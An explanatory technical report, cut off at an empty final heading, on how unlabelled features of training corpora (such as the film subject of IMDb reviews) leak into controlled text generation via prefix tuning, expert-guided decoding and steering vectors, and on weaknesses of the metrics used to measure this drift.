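# How unlabelled features of training data leak into controlled text generation

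## Controlled generation and the attributes nobody labelled

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a topic or a sentiment. The property is called an attribute, and it takes one of several values, for example positive or negative for sentiment, and sports or business for topic. The user supplies a prompt and a value, and the model has to continue the prompt naturally in text that has that value. Given the prompt "There is" and the topic sports, a good system might describe a tennis match. Typical applications include chatbots with a set tone, automatic news writing and the removal of abusive language.

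Developers usually control an attribute of generated text by training the model on examples labelled for that attribute. These examples also share properties that nobody labelled. Film reviews labelled positive or negative, for example, are all about films, so a model trained on the positive ones may learn to write about films as well as to write positively. Its output can then drift toward the unlabelled property and away from the one the user wanted, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) named "attribute transfer" in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*.

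### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$P(x_t = i \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

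Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. Adding 1 to only the lowest logit raises that token's probability from 9% to 21%. So a modest change to the logits can change what a text goes on to say, and the effect can build up because each token becomes part of the context for the next one. For example, a continuation that has already mentioned a cinema is more likely to mention an actor.

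### Three families of control

The most direct approach is further training on text that has the wanted value. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang (2021) introduced in *Prefix-Tuning*, freezes the model and trains only a short run of vectors placed before the text's own activations (the numbers the model computes internally) at every layer. These vectors influence later tokens much as extra words at the start of the prompt would. In Li and Liang's main experiments, the prefix was about 0.1% of the size of the model's parameters. To get a prefix for positive sentiment, a developer adjusts the vectors until the model gives a higher probability to the full text of the positive examples in the corpus, including plot summary as well as praise.

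Other methods leave the base model (the language model before any training or steering for control) as it is and change its token probabilities during generation. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one smaller model, the expert, on text with the wanted value and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite value. At each step they add the difference between the two to the base model's logits:

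$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of control. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar approach with a single small model that can write under either of two labels. It applies Bayes' rule to the model's two sets of predictions to calculate, for each possible next token, the probability that the text would have the wanted label if that token were added. It then raises this probability to a power and multiplies the base model's probability for the token by the result. Both methods need a labelled corpus to train the small models.

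Steering vectors act earlier, on the activations inside the model. In the additive form, which Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) set out in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, a developer adds a fixed direction $\hat{v}$ to the activation $h$ at some layer while the model is generating:

$$h^{\text{steer}} = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

The direction usually comes from contrasting examples. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) run the model on pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, which stands for the behaviour they want in one prompt and its opposite in the other. They subtract one activation from the other, average the differences over many pairs, and add the result at every position after the user's prompt. Activation Addition, an older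 method, uses a single pair. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) counts both methods among the most common.

### Three corpora and what they leave out

Much of the work on unlabelled attributes uses the same few public collections. One is the IMDb corpus of film reviews, which are labelled for sentiment. Its documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, reports 50,000 labelled reviews, half of them positive. No film has more than 30 reviews, because reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings. This limit partly controls for one unlabelled attribute, the identity of the film. The subject of cinema, the film's genre and the habits of people who write reviews online are also unlabelled, and balancing the sentiment does not remove them.

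AGNews is a collection of news items labelled by topic (world, sports, business or sci/tech). Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built the version in common use from an archive of nearly 500,000 articles. They kept the four largest categories, with 30,000 training items in each, and used only the title and description of each article. AGNews has no sentiment labels, although news is not neutral in sentiment. IMDb, by contrast, has labels for sentiment but not for topic.

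The third source, Yelp, consists of customers' reviews of businesses, especially restaurants. Researchers have made many versions of it, and whether the kind of food is labelled depends on the version. The polarity version by Zhang, Zhao and LeCun has 280,000 training reviews for each sentiment and no other labels. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, a survey by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), lists another version that also has labels for the reviewer's gender and the kind of eatery, such as American, Asian or dessert.

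### Explicit attributes, implicit attributes and attribute transfer

Ma and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit attributes. An explicit attribute is labelled in the training data and is the one the user wants to control, such as sentiment in IMDb or topic in AGNews. An implicit attribute is present in the data but unlabelled, such as topic in IMDb. Their topic classifier had only the four AGNews categories, so their paper gives the implicit attribute of the IMDb reviews as "sci/tech", although the reviews are about films.

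Attribute transfer, as they define it, happens in stages. Training on the corpus makes the model more likely to write text with the implicit attribute. Once it has written such text, it is also more likely to continue with content that has an undesired value of the explicit attribute. The generated text ends up strong in the implicit attribute and weak in the desired one.

One of their test prompts was "The potato", with negative sentiment as the target. A model steered by a variant of prefix tuning trained on IMDb continued it with potato chips and biscuits that "come up with the idea of making a film", which was "supposedly" a true picture of student life. Neither the prompt nor the target called for a film, and apart from "supposedly" there is little negative about the sentence. Focused prefix tuning, the remedy Ma and colleagues propose, gave a plainly negative continuation that was still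 about potatoes, describing potato bombs as "one of the dumbest inventions ever".

A third continuation, produced by another version of the remedy, describes a "potato crossing movie" that was stupid, rushed and poorly acted. The implicit attribute, film, appears, but the negative sentiment is still strong. The definition combines two events, the appearance of the implicit attribute and the weakening of the desired one, and only the first occurs here. A few samples selected for a paper can't show how often either event happens, but they do show that one can happen without the other, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

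The phrase "attribute transfer" has an older and quite different meaning, which can mislead anyone searching the literature. In work on rewriting, it means deliberately changing an attribute of an existing sentence. Jin and colleagues give the example of turning the informal "Gotta go ASAP" into "We have to leave as soon as we can". In their notation, ordinary controlled generation models $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of a text $x$ given an attribute value $a$. Rewriting models $p(x \mid a, x')$, where the original sentence $x'$ constrains the content. *IMaT* (2019), a paper on such rewriting, requires the new sentence to have the target attribute, keep the content of the source and read fluently. Ma and colleagues use the phrase for a fault, which can occur without any source sentence. From here on, this report uses their meaning.

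### Corpus-wide and label-linked tendencies

Neither definition settles how the implicit attribute is spread across the labels, and a good deal turns on that. Call it a corpus-wide tendency when the attribute is about equally common under every value of the label. The subject matter of IMDb is as clean a case as one could want:

| IMDb, labelled reviews | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| About a film | 25,000 | 25,000 |
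| About anything else | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the label of a review tells you nothing about its subject, because the subject never varies.

A label-linked tendency is more common under one value of the label than under another. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, made one on purpose. They selected Yelp reviews so that 90% of the restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of the reviews of other businesses were negative. For every 1,000 reviews, and supposing for simplicity that half concern restaurants, the counts would be:

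| Yelp, skewed selection | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| About a restaurant | 450 | 50 |
| About another business | 50 | 450 |

The label now strongly predicts the subject, because nine in ten positive reviews are about restaurants, compared with one in ten negative reviews. In Hu and Li's causal terms, the business category is a confounder, a variable that influences both the label and the text, so the two are correlated for a reason other than the label's own effect.

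A developer who trains on the positive texts alone faces much the same problem with both corpora, since nearly every training text is about films in one and restaurants in the other. The corpora differ when a method compares the labels, as DExperts does. Its formula in effect multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of its probability under the expert to its probability under the anti-expert, raised to the power $\alpha$. If the expert and anti-expert are trained on the two halves of IMDb, the word "cinema" should be about equally likely under both, so the ratio is close to 1 and the formula barely changes the word's probability. In the skewed Yelp selection, a word that occurs only in restaurant reviews, and equally often in good and bad ones, is nine times as frequent in the positive texts as in the negative ones, so the formula would make it more likely.

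Krause and colleagues make the cancelling half of this argument for GeDi and report a relevant experiment. They trained small models on IMDb, prompted them with the openings of book chapters, and asked human raters whether the continuations resembled film reviews. When the small models wrote the text themselves, 55% to 65% of the continuations did, depending on the model and the target sentiment. When the same models only guided a larger one, GPT2-XL, the figure was between 2% and 16%. This is good evidence that models trained directly on film reviews reproduce features of the reviews besides sentiment. Liu and colleagues saw the same in their own sentiment experts, which "tend to steer every generation toward movies". The experiment is weaker evidence for the cancelling. GPT2-XL without any guidance produced something like a film review only 3% of the time, so part of the improvement must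 come from using a different model to write the text. The 16% figure, from one of the negative-sentiment settings, also suggests that some of the film vocabulary got through.

Xenos and colleagues write that when a steering vector is built from contrasting pairs of examples, the contrast can cancel the features that the two sides share, but systematic differences in topic, style, formatting or length may stay mixed into the direction. Panickssery and colleagues try to leave as few such differences as possible by using the same question for both sides of each pair.

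"Corpus-wide" and "label-linked" are descriptive labels, not established terms. Papers often conflate the two cases or consider only one. Hu and Li, for example, also test on a popular Yelp collection of only restaurant reviews and call it unbiased. It is unbiased by their standard, since a subject that never varies cannot be correlated with sentiment, but it has a very strong implicit attribute by the standard of Ma and colleagues.

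The opposite happens in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, which takes the terms explicit and implicit from Ma and colleagues and applies them to correlations between attributes. It counts a correlation as imbalanced when, among the texts with one label, those with one implicit value far outnumber those with the opposite value. Both tables above meet that condition, with 25,000 texts against 0 in the positive column for IMDb and 450 against 50 for Yelp. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the columns, because checking a single column shows an imbalance in both.

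AGNews shows why the confusion arises so easily. Ma and colleagues treat negative sentiment as a tendency of the whole dataset, while the 2024 paper ties it to the world and business topics, which include stories about wars and inflation. Both may be right, since a corpus can lean negative under every label and more so under some. Comparing the labels would then remove only the negativity they share.

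## Why training on one label teaches the rest of the corpus

When a developer trains a model to write positive text, the label "positive" decides which texts go into the training set. After that it plays no further part. For prefix tuning, Ma and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

$$-\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}^{a}} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, H_\phi, \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}^{a}$ is the set of texts with label $a$, $H_\phi$ is the prefix and $\theta$ is the base model's frozen parameters. The sum weights every token of every text equally, so making "cinematography" more probable where a reviewer wrote it lowers the total just as making "wonderful" more probable does. Full fine-tuning minimises the same sum but changes $\theta$ itself. Both are forms of maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts parameters to make the training texts as probable as possible.

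Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the total is lowest when the model's distribution over texts equals $p(x \mid a)$, the distribution of texts with label $a$ in the corpus. Let $z$ stand for an unlabelled attribute, such as the subject of the text. The rules of probability then give

$$p(x \mid a) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\, p(z \mid a)$$

The first factor describes texts that have this label and this subject. The second is the share of texts with this label that have this subject. A model that fits the left-hand side reproduces both, so it inherits any correlation between label and subject, as Hu and Li point out. In one of their examples, a model that writes biographies from a gender label tends to produce nurses and yoga teachers for women, and architects and attorneys for men.

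For IMDb, $p(\text{film} \mid \text{positive})$ is 1, so a perfectly fitted model would generate text only about films. Whether that counts as drift depends on what the user wants. Under the derivation, there is no drift when $p(z \mid a)$ matches the user's desired mix of subjects, as it does for someone who wants positive film reviews.

### How much of the training signal concerns the label

A standard identity in information theory shows how small a part of the signal the label can account for. Write $q$ for the base model's distribution over texts. Averaged over the labels, the room for improvement is

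$$\sum_a p(a)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid a) \,\|\, q\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, q\big) + I(x; a)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how many bits per text a predictor loses by using the wrong distribution. The first term on the right is the gain from learning the corpus's overall characteristics, including its subject, length and style. The second term, the mutual information, is what the label adds. It cannot exceed the information in the label, which is one bit per text for two equally common sentiments and two bits for the four equally common topics of AGNews.

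The first term has no such limit. Suppose that learning to write like a film reviewer improved the prediction of each token by only a tenth of a bit (an invented figure). Over a 200-token review, the gain would be 20 bits, compared with at most one bit for the sentiment.

It takes only one bit to specify whether a review is positive, and a model that fits the data fully learns this too. But a small prefix or a short training run may fit the data only partly, and then most of the possible improvement in fit comes from features that all the reviews share. Given the identity, it is unsurprising that a model trained for sentiment also learns a good deal about cinema, though the identity does not determine the order in which a model learns features, and sentiment may be easy to learn early.

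### Setting the label instead of observing it

Hu and Li propose targeting a different distribution, $p(x \mid do(a))$. The notation comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal theory, where *do* means setting a variable by intervening. The ordinary $p(x \mid a)$ describes texts that happen to have label $a$, while $p(x \mid do(a))$ describes the texts that would result from setting the label to $a$ and leaving the other circumstances as they were.

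Calculating it requires a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In Hu and Li's graph, the label $a$ has an arrow to the text $x$, and the confounder $z$ has arrows to both. For a restaurant review, $z$ might include the restaurant's popularity and the customer's tastes, which affect both the rating and the content of the review. Nobody can measure these directly, so the graph has a fourth variable $c$, a proxy such as the type of food, which depends on $z$ and is easier to record.

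Setting the label by hand deletes the arrow from $z$ to $a$, so the label's own influence is the only remaining link between label and text. The backdoor adjustment, a standard result in causal inference, turns this into a formula:

$$p(x \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\, p(z)$$

The only change from the earlier sum is that $p(z)$ replaces $p(z \mid a)$. To generate text this way, a program draws $z$ from the whole corpus regardless of the label, then writes a text that fits both $z$ and the label $a$.

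In the skewed Yelp selection, 90% of the restaurant reviews and 10% of the others are positive. If the two categories are the same size, an ordinary model of positive text would write about restaurants 90% of the time, and a model of negative text 10% of the time. After the adjustment, both models would write about restaurants 50% of the time, because half of the reviews are about restaurants.

Reweighting the training texts gives the same result. Hu and Li suggest this version, in which each text gets the weight $p(a)/p(a \mid z)$, as a possible way to correct an already trained model. A positive restaurant review then counts as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 of a review, and a positive review of another business counts as 0.5/0.1, or 5. Out of 1,000 reviews, the 450 positive ones about restaurants and the 50 positive ones about other businesses would each count as 250. The drawback is that half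 the weight of the positive reviews rests on 50 texts, and any quirk of those 50 counts five times. If the skew were 99% instead of 90%, that half would rest on five texts. At 100%, there would be no positive reviews of other businesses to reweight.

The user's prompt also affects the subject. Suppose a prompt is five times as likely to open a review of another business as a restaurant review (again an invented number). In the skewed data, the prompt lowers the odds of a restaurant from 9:1 to 9:5, which is still a probability of 64%. With the adjustment, the odds start even and fall to 1:5, or about 17%. If the corpus contained only film reviews, a perfectly fitted model would write film reviews whatever the prompt. Real prefixes fit less well, and some of the base model's knowledge survives, which may be how a continuation about potato chips can end up being about making a film.

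The adjustment does not remove a tendency shared by the whole corpus. In IMDb, $p(\text{film})$ and $p(\text{film} \mid \text{positive})$ are both 1, so the two formulas give the same result. Even when a tendency is linked to the label, the adjustment restores the mix of the whole corpus rather than an even mix. If restaurants made up 80% of the reviews, with the same rates of praise as before, the ordinary model would write about them 97% of the time and the adjusted one 80%. Removing what all the texts share requires either other texts or a way to subtract what the model learns from the whole corpus. Ma and colleagues take the second approach.

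A harder problem is deciding which attributes are confounders. Suppose that negative reviews often mention waiting times. Certain restaurants may always be crowded, and the crowding may cause both the waits and the low ratings. Or complaining about the wait may be how customers express annoyance, in which case the complaints are part of the label's effect on the text. Adjusting for them would then make a positive model produce complaints about waiting as often as a negative one.

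The labelled texts fit both explanations equally well. Hu and Li criticize earlier models for this problem. Those models had hidden variables but no information about the confounder, so their causal effects were not identifiable, meaning that the data could not determine them. Hu and Li's own model therefore needs the proxy $c$, though only for a small part of the data, such as 1% to 5%. The proxy helps the model find $z$, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether $z$ is a cause of the label or a consequence of it. The graph assumes that $z$ is a cause.

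### From the wrong subject to the wrong sentiment

The maximum likelihood argument explains why the implicit attribute appears, but it doesn't by itself explain why control over the desired attribute weakens. Every text in the positive training set is positive, so a model that matched $p(x \mid \text{positive})$ exactly would always write positive text, however often it wrote about films. Any loss of control must come from an incomplete fit, from prompts unlike the training texts, or from something that happens as the text gets longer.

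Ma and colleagues favour the last of these, since they regard implicit attributes as "related to undesired explicit attributes". Their argument holds only if the implicit attribute persists once it has appeared and is associated with the wrong value of the label. Persistence is plausible for any language model, since each token becomes context for the next.

The link with the wrong value is easier to believe for AGNews than for IMDb. In AGNews, where Ma and colleagues take negative sentiment as the implicit attribute, a sports story that turns gloomy starts to resemble reports of wars and disasters, so the model could drift from sport into world news. In IMDb it is hard to see where the link would come from. Half of the film reviews are positive, and the prefix for positive sentiment was trained only on those, so writing about films should, if anything, bring the model closer to its positive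 training texts. The negative sentiment would have to come from another source, such as the base model, if its writing about films were gloomier than the rest of its output. Ma and colleagues do not examine that possibility.

A simple chain with two states shows what the argument would predict if both requirements held. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose each sentence is either on the implicit topic or off it. If a sentence is off the topic, the next one has a 0.2 chance of entering it. If it is on the topic, the next has a 0.05 chance of leaving. With $s_n$ as the share of texts whose $n$th sentence is on the topic,

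$$s_{n+1} = 0.95\, s_n + 0.2\,(1 - s_n)$$

The share settles where entries and exits balance, at $0.2/(0.2+0.05) = 0.8$. Let the first sentence be on the topic in 30% of texts, and let the desired sentiment hold in 70% of the sentences on the topic and 90% of the others:

| Sentence | On the implicit topic | With the desired sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 84% |
| 2 | 43% | 82% |
| 3 | 52% | 80% |
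| 5 | 64% | 77% |
| 10 | 76% | 75% |
| 20 | 80% | 74% |

Most of the damage occurs in the first few sentences, because the distance to 80% shrinks by a quarter at each step.

The decline depends on the starting point as much as on persistence. If the first sentence were on the topic in 80% of texts, nothing would change with length. If half the texts start on a topic, and texts are as likely to move onto it as off it, the share stays at half however long each stretch on the topic lasts. If the sentiment held equally often on and off the topic, the subject would drift without affecting control. So a model can show strong persistence without any attribute transfer.

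Ma and colleagues did not test this second step. They scored complete continuations and compared models, so their results cannot show whether the talk about films came before the loss of sentiment or caused it. A direct test would keep the model and prompt fixed, insert a neutral sentence about either a film or something else, and compare the sentiment of the text that follows.

### Does control fade as a text gets longer?

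It does in at least some systems. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined texts generated by Air-Decoding, a relative of GeDi that uses prefixes. It split the texts into halves and used a classifier to score each half's relevance, from 0 to 100, to the wanted attribute.

| Length and target | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens, sentiment | 94.33 | 91.83 |
| 512 tokens, sentiment | 92.47 | 74.93 |
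| 256 tokens, topic | 93.45 | 86.05 |
| 512 tokens, topic | 88.23 | 74.90 |

The pattern is what the chain would lead one to expect, but Yang and colleagues have a different explanation. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes each new activation partly as a weighted average over all earlier positions. The weights, which they call attention, add up to 1. As the text grows, a prefix of fixed length has to share this total with more and more positions. If all positions have the same expected score before the softmax, a prefix of length $l_{\text{pre}}$ in a sequence of length $l$ receives on average

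$$\mathbb{E}[A_P] = \frac{l_{\text{pre}}}{l}$$

If attention were uniform, a prefix of 10 positions would get 10% of it in a sequence of 100 and 2% in a sequence of 500. Real scores are not uniform, but the prefix's share still decays as $1/l$, where $l$ is the sequence length, so long as its advantage over the other positions stays bounded. The measured attention fits such a curve closely. Yang and colleagues added a bonus to the prefix's attention scores that grows with the logarithm of the length, which improved control of long texts for six prefix methods. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a stronger control signal would probably help regardless of why it had weakened.

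The experiments on length count against attribute transfer as the main cause here. Control declined with length even though the sentiment prefixes were written instructions, such as "A positive text:", rather than vectors trained on reviews. No control corpus shaped those prefixes, so a corpus's unlabelled attributes cannot have leaked through them.

The two explanations predict different changes in the implicit attribute. A prefix trained on film reviews learns both their sentiment and their subject. If the prefix's influence simply fades, talk of films should fade too, or at least have no reason to grow, whereas under attribute transfer it should increase as the sentiment weakens. Scoring both attributes in each half of the text would help to tell the explanations apart, but the comparison of halves covers only the wanted attribute.

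The pattern is similar in conversations. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns for each of several methods and compared the first three turns with the last three. With an ordinary instruction in the system prompt, the share of replies that expressed the wanted concept fell from 91% to 71%, and the replies stayed fluent. With a plain mean-difference steering vector, that share stayed at about 50%, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% as the model began repeating itself in loops. The loops are an example of text making more of the same text likely, not of drift toward an unlabelled attribute, which the experiment did not measure.

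Some further evidence comes from *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, in which Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models for text about people in various occupations and compared the mix of genders and sentiments with a target mix. When the target is an even split between men and women, the error is the average distance from 50%. On British occupations, their fine-tuning method reduced the error of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.046 when the prompt asked for the gender outright. When the prompt asked for a story about a day in the person's life, the error was 0.34, the same as without fine-tuning, which corresponds to a typical split of about 84 to 16. Sentiment in stories was easier to change, and fine-tuning cut its error from 0.35 to about 0.22 on average across four models.

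The experiment by Jiang and colleagues is weak evidence for the feedback argument. They suggest that a model's built-in associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer. That may be true, but they compared two tasks, not earlier and later parts of one text. The tasks differ in more than length, because a story leaves the gender implicit and a second language model has to judge it. The associations also come from the base model's original training, not from a corpus used for control. The contrast between gender and sentiment suggests that the choice of attribute matters at least as much as length.

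### The same problem in a steering vector

A steering vector involves no maximum-likelihood training, but it can pick up a topic by simple arithmetic. Suppose that the activation for text $i$ is a sum of parts:

$$h_i = m + s_i\, c + t_i\, u + e_i$$

Here $m$ is common to all texts, $c$ is the direction of the wanted concept and $u$ the direction of an unlabelled topic. The numbers $s_i$ and $t_i$ are 1 if the text has the concept or the topic and 0 if not, and $e_i$ is noise that averages out. Let $\pi_+$ be the share of texts on the topic among those with the concept, and $\pi_-$ the share among those without it. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

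$$v = \bar{h}_+ - \bar{h}_- = c + (\pi_+ - \pi_-)\, u$$

If the two halves of IMDb supply the examples, both shares are 1 and the film direction cancels. With the skewed Yelp reviews, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the vector is $c + 0.8u$. If $c$ and $u$ are equally long and at right angles, this vector lies about 39 degrees away from the concept. A developer who scales it to a fixed strength gets only 78% of that strength along $c$, with 62% along $u$. In this example, the calculation therefore predicts both parts of attribute transfer, a push toward the topic and a weaker push than intended toward the concept. Raising the strength restores the push toward the concept but also increases the push toward the topic. Because the program adds the same vector at every position, the calculation does not predict that the effect grows with length.

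Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the best possible vector in one sense. It minimises the average squared distance between the positive activations and the shifted negative ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$$

The theorem holds for any set of pairs with finite means, including contaminated ones. For the skewed reviews, the minimiser is $c + 0.8u$ because shifting the topic brings the negative examples closer to the positive ones. Im and Li note that the result depends on the quality of the dataset.

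The topic is only one candidate for $u$. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), the two sets of prompts often also differ in syntax, shared words, answer format or task framing. Each difference adds its own term to the vector.

Which features cancel also depends on what the developer subtracts. If the developer compares positive film reviews with general text instead of negative film reviews, and perhaps 2% of the general text concerns films, the weight on the film direction rises from 0 to 0.98. Some methods subtract the average over many classes instead of a single opposite. This helps if all the classes share the topic, but not much if only one of them does. For example, if there are ten classes, and 90% of the target class is on the topic but only 10% of each of the others, the average share is 18%. Subtracting that average instead of a single opposite lowers the weight only from 0.8 to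 0.72.

*TopoSteer* (2026) describes this cancelling in real activations. Each question in its data has the answers Yes and No, one of which matches the behaviour under study. The difference within each pair therefore includes the Yes-minus-No direction, with a plus sign if Yes is the matching answer and a minus sign if No is. The examples form two clusters of 350, one for each sign, so these contributions cancel in the mean. If the split were 630 to 70, the mean would include the Yes-minus-No direction with the same coefficient of 0.8.

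Balance protects the mean of the differences, but not every other method of extracting a direction. A method that finds the direction of greatest variation among the differences could well return the gap between those two clusters, which is large but unrelated to the behaviour.

Taking both groups from the same source doesn't guarantee balance either. *SEAL*, a method for steering a model's step-by-step reasoning, subtracts the mean activation during routine steps from the mean at the boundaries between steps in the same maths problem. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that traces of the problem's subject and difficulty stay in the vector, because boundaries tend to come at harder or more uncertain moments. The paper also mentions that the groups differ in size. In the additive model, that would do no harm by itself because each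 mean is divided by its own count, so the leak comes from the difference in position. The proposed repair removes the directions that the question alone produces, but it would also remove part of the wanted signal if the two overlapped.

In the extreme case, the concept and the unwanted attribute coincide in the data. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that fail to recognise contradictions, such as the claim that Alice is married to Alice. They built the steering vector from the difference between successes and failures. On the contradiction items, successes are almost always "contradiction" answers and failures are "entailment" answers, so $\pi_+ - \pi_-$ is close to 1 and the vector should mostly capture a preference for one answer. More data of the same kind would not separate that preference from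 better reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos list balancing the groups by answer as one possible remedy, which requires examples where success does not coincide with answering "contradiction".

All of this assumes that the parts add. If praise of a restaurant and praise of a plumber point in different directions, there is no single $c$. Removing $u$ from a vector built on a sample skewed toward restaurants then still leaves a vector suited mainly to restaurants.

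A contaminated vector may also be harmless. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the fact that many directions in a model's activations have no first-order effect on its logits. Adding such a direction to a steering vector changes the vector but not the output. In experiments on five traits and two model families, perturbations orthogonal to the steering vector made no detectable difference to behaviour. If $u$ were such a direction, its coefficient of 0.8 would cause no drift. A topic direction is unlikely to be one, though, because a model's representation of the topic presumably affects which words it produces.

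## How the drift is measured and where the measures fail

Researchers measure drift by generating many texts with a controlled model and scoring them with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise an attribute. Most of the published evidence comes from four such measures.

### Four measures on one set of outputs

The relevance of the desired attribute is the average score, from 0 to 100, that a classifier gives the texts for having the value the user requested. Some papers instead report the percentage of texts that the classifier assigns to that value. The relevance of the implicit attribute is the same average for something nobody requested, such as being about a restaurant. Ma and colleagues convert this second figure into a bias score, treating 50 as unbiased:

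$$\text{bias} = |R_{\text{implicit}} - 50|$$

The fourth measure, the confounder match rate, comes from Hu and Li. A classifier predicts the confounder's value for each text, and the researcher counts how often that value agrees with the requested attribute. With the skewed Yelp reviews, a text matches if it is about a restaurant when the request was for positive text, or about another business when the request was for negative text. A rate of 50% means no link between the confounder and the requested attribute.

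Here are eight invented outputs. The classifier predicts "restaurant" when the restaurant score is above 50.

| Output | Requested sentiment | Score for that sentiment | Score for "restaurant" | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 95 | 90 | Yes |
| 2 | Positive | 85 | 80 | Yes |
| 3 | Positive | 90 | 95 | Yes |
| 4 | Positive | 70 | 15 | No |
| 5 | Negative | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| 6 | Negative | 90 | 20 | Yes |
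| 7 | Negative | 45 | 70 | No |
| 8 | Negative | 85 | 20 | Yes |

The relevance of the desired sentiment is 80. The relevance of "restaurant" is 50, so the bias score is 0. The match rate is six out of eight, or 75%.

The positive texts average 70 for "restaurant" and the negative ones 30. These deviations cancel in the overall average, so the bias is 0 despite the drift. Computing the bias separately for each requested sentiment would give 20 both times.

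The match rate has the opposite blind spot. If all eight texts scored 95 for "restaurant", the bias would be 45, but the match rate would be 50%, because the four positive requests would match and the four negative ones would not. With equal numbers of positive and negative requests,

$$\text{match} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_+ - \pi_-)$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of restaurant texts among the positive and negative outputs. The match rate therefore detects only label-linked tendencies. It also depends on the mix of requests. If 80% of the requests were positive and every text was about a restaurant, the rate would be 80% with no link at all.

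### A classifier with no category for films

Ma and colleagues' topic classifier has only the four AGNews categories as possible labels, and it labels up to 98% of the IMDb reviews "sci/tech". An ordinary four-way classifier applies softmax to four logits to produce scores that add up to 100. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −5 for sci/tech and −8 for each of the others give sci/tech a score of 87, the same as logits of 5 and 2 would. A text that fits none of the four categories can therefore get a high score for the closest one.

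Ma and colleagues may not have used a classifier of this kind. For topics, they followed the set-up in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022). *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) reports that this set-up used a separate yes/no classifier for each topic. Ma and colleagues' own results also suggest separate classifiers. Their base model, GPT-2, does not use the requested topic, so if the scores for each text added up to 100, they should average about 25 over the four topics. The reported average is 33.79.

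Yes/no classifiers can reject a film review under all four headings, but these were trained only on news. The sci/tech classifier was trained to separate technology stories from stories about wars, matches and markets, so it could classify a film review as sci/tech simply because the review mentions none of those. The score may still work as a rough detector of text that resembles IMDb, but how well it works depends on how often it also rises for text unrelated to films.

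Adding a category for films, or one for "none of these", would avoid the problem. Krause and colleagues in effect did this by asking people directly whether a text resembled a film review, and Hu and Li's category of "other" businesses can include anything that is not a restaurant. The wording of such an option matters. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) prompts a language model to classify sentiment, topic and formality, and allows the answer "none" only for text too garbled to interpret, so a clear text on an unlisted subject would not qualify.

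### What a neutral score would be

The reference point of 50 does not suit a choice among four topics. Texts spread evenly over the four would average 25 for sci/tech, which gives a bias of 25. Texts with a relevance of 75 get the same bias, although they score three times as high on the implicit attribute. A remedy that lowered the relevance from 50 to 25 would raise the bias from 0 to 25, which counts as a deterioration. With yes/no classifiers, a score of 50 means that the classifier is undecided about a single text, which has little to do with how much ordinary text is on the topic.

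A better reference is the base model's score on the same prompts. On the sentiment prompts, GPT-2 had a bias of 27.45 before any training on film reviews. Because the formula discards the sign, the topic relevance could be either 77.45 or 22.55. In the first case, the classifier treats most ordinary text as sci/tech, and training on IMDb could add at most 23 points. In the second, training could raise topic relevance by 55 points, to 77.45, without changing the bias score.

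The prompts can also introduce the implicit attribute. One of the fifteen used for sentiment is "The movie", which would lead almost any model to write about films.

The design of the test determines the reference score for the desired attribute. If half the requests are for each of two sentiments, a model that ignores the request scores about 50, whatever it writes. With four mutually exclusive topics, it scores about 25.

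### Evaluators that share the skew

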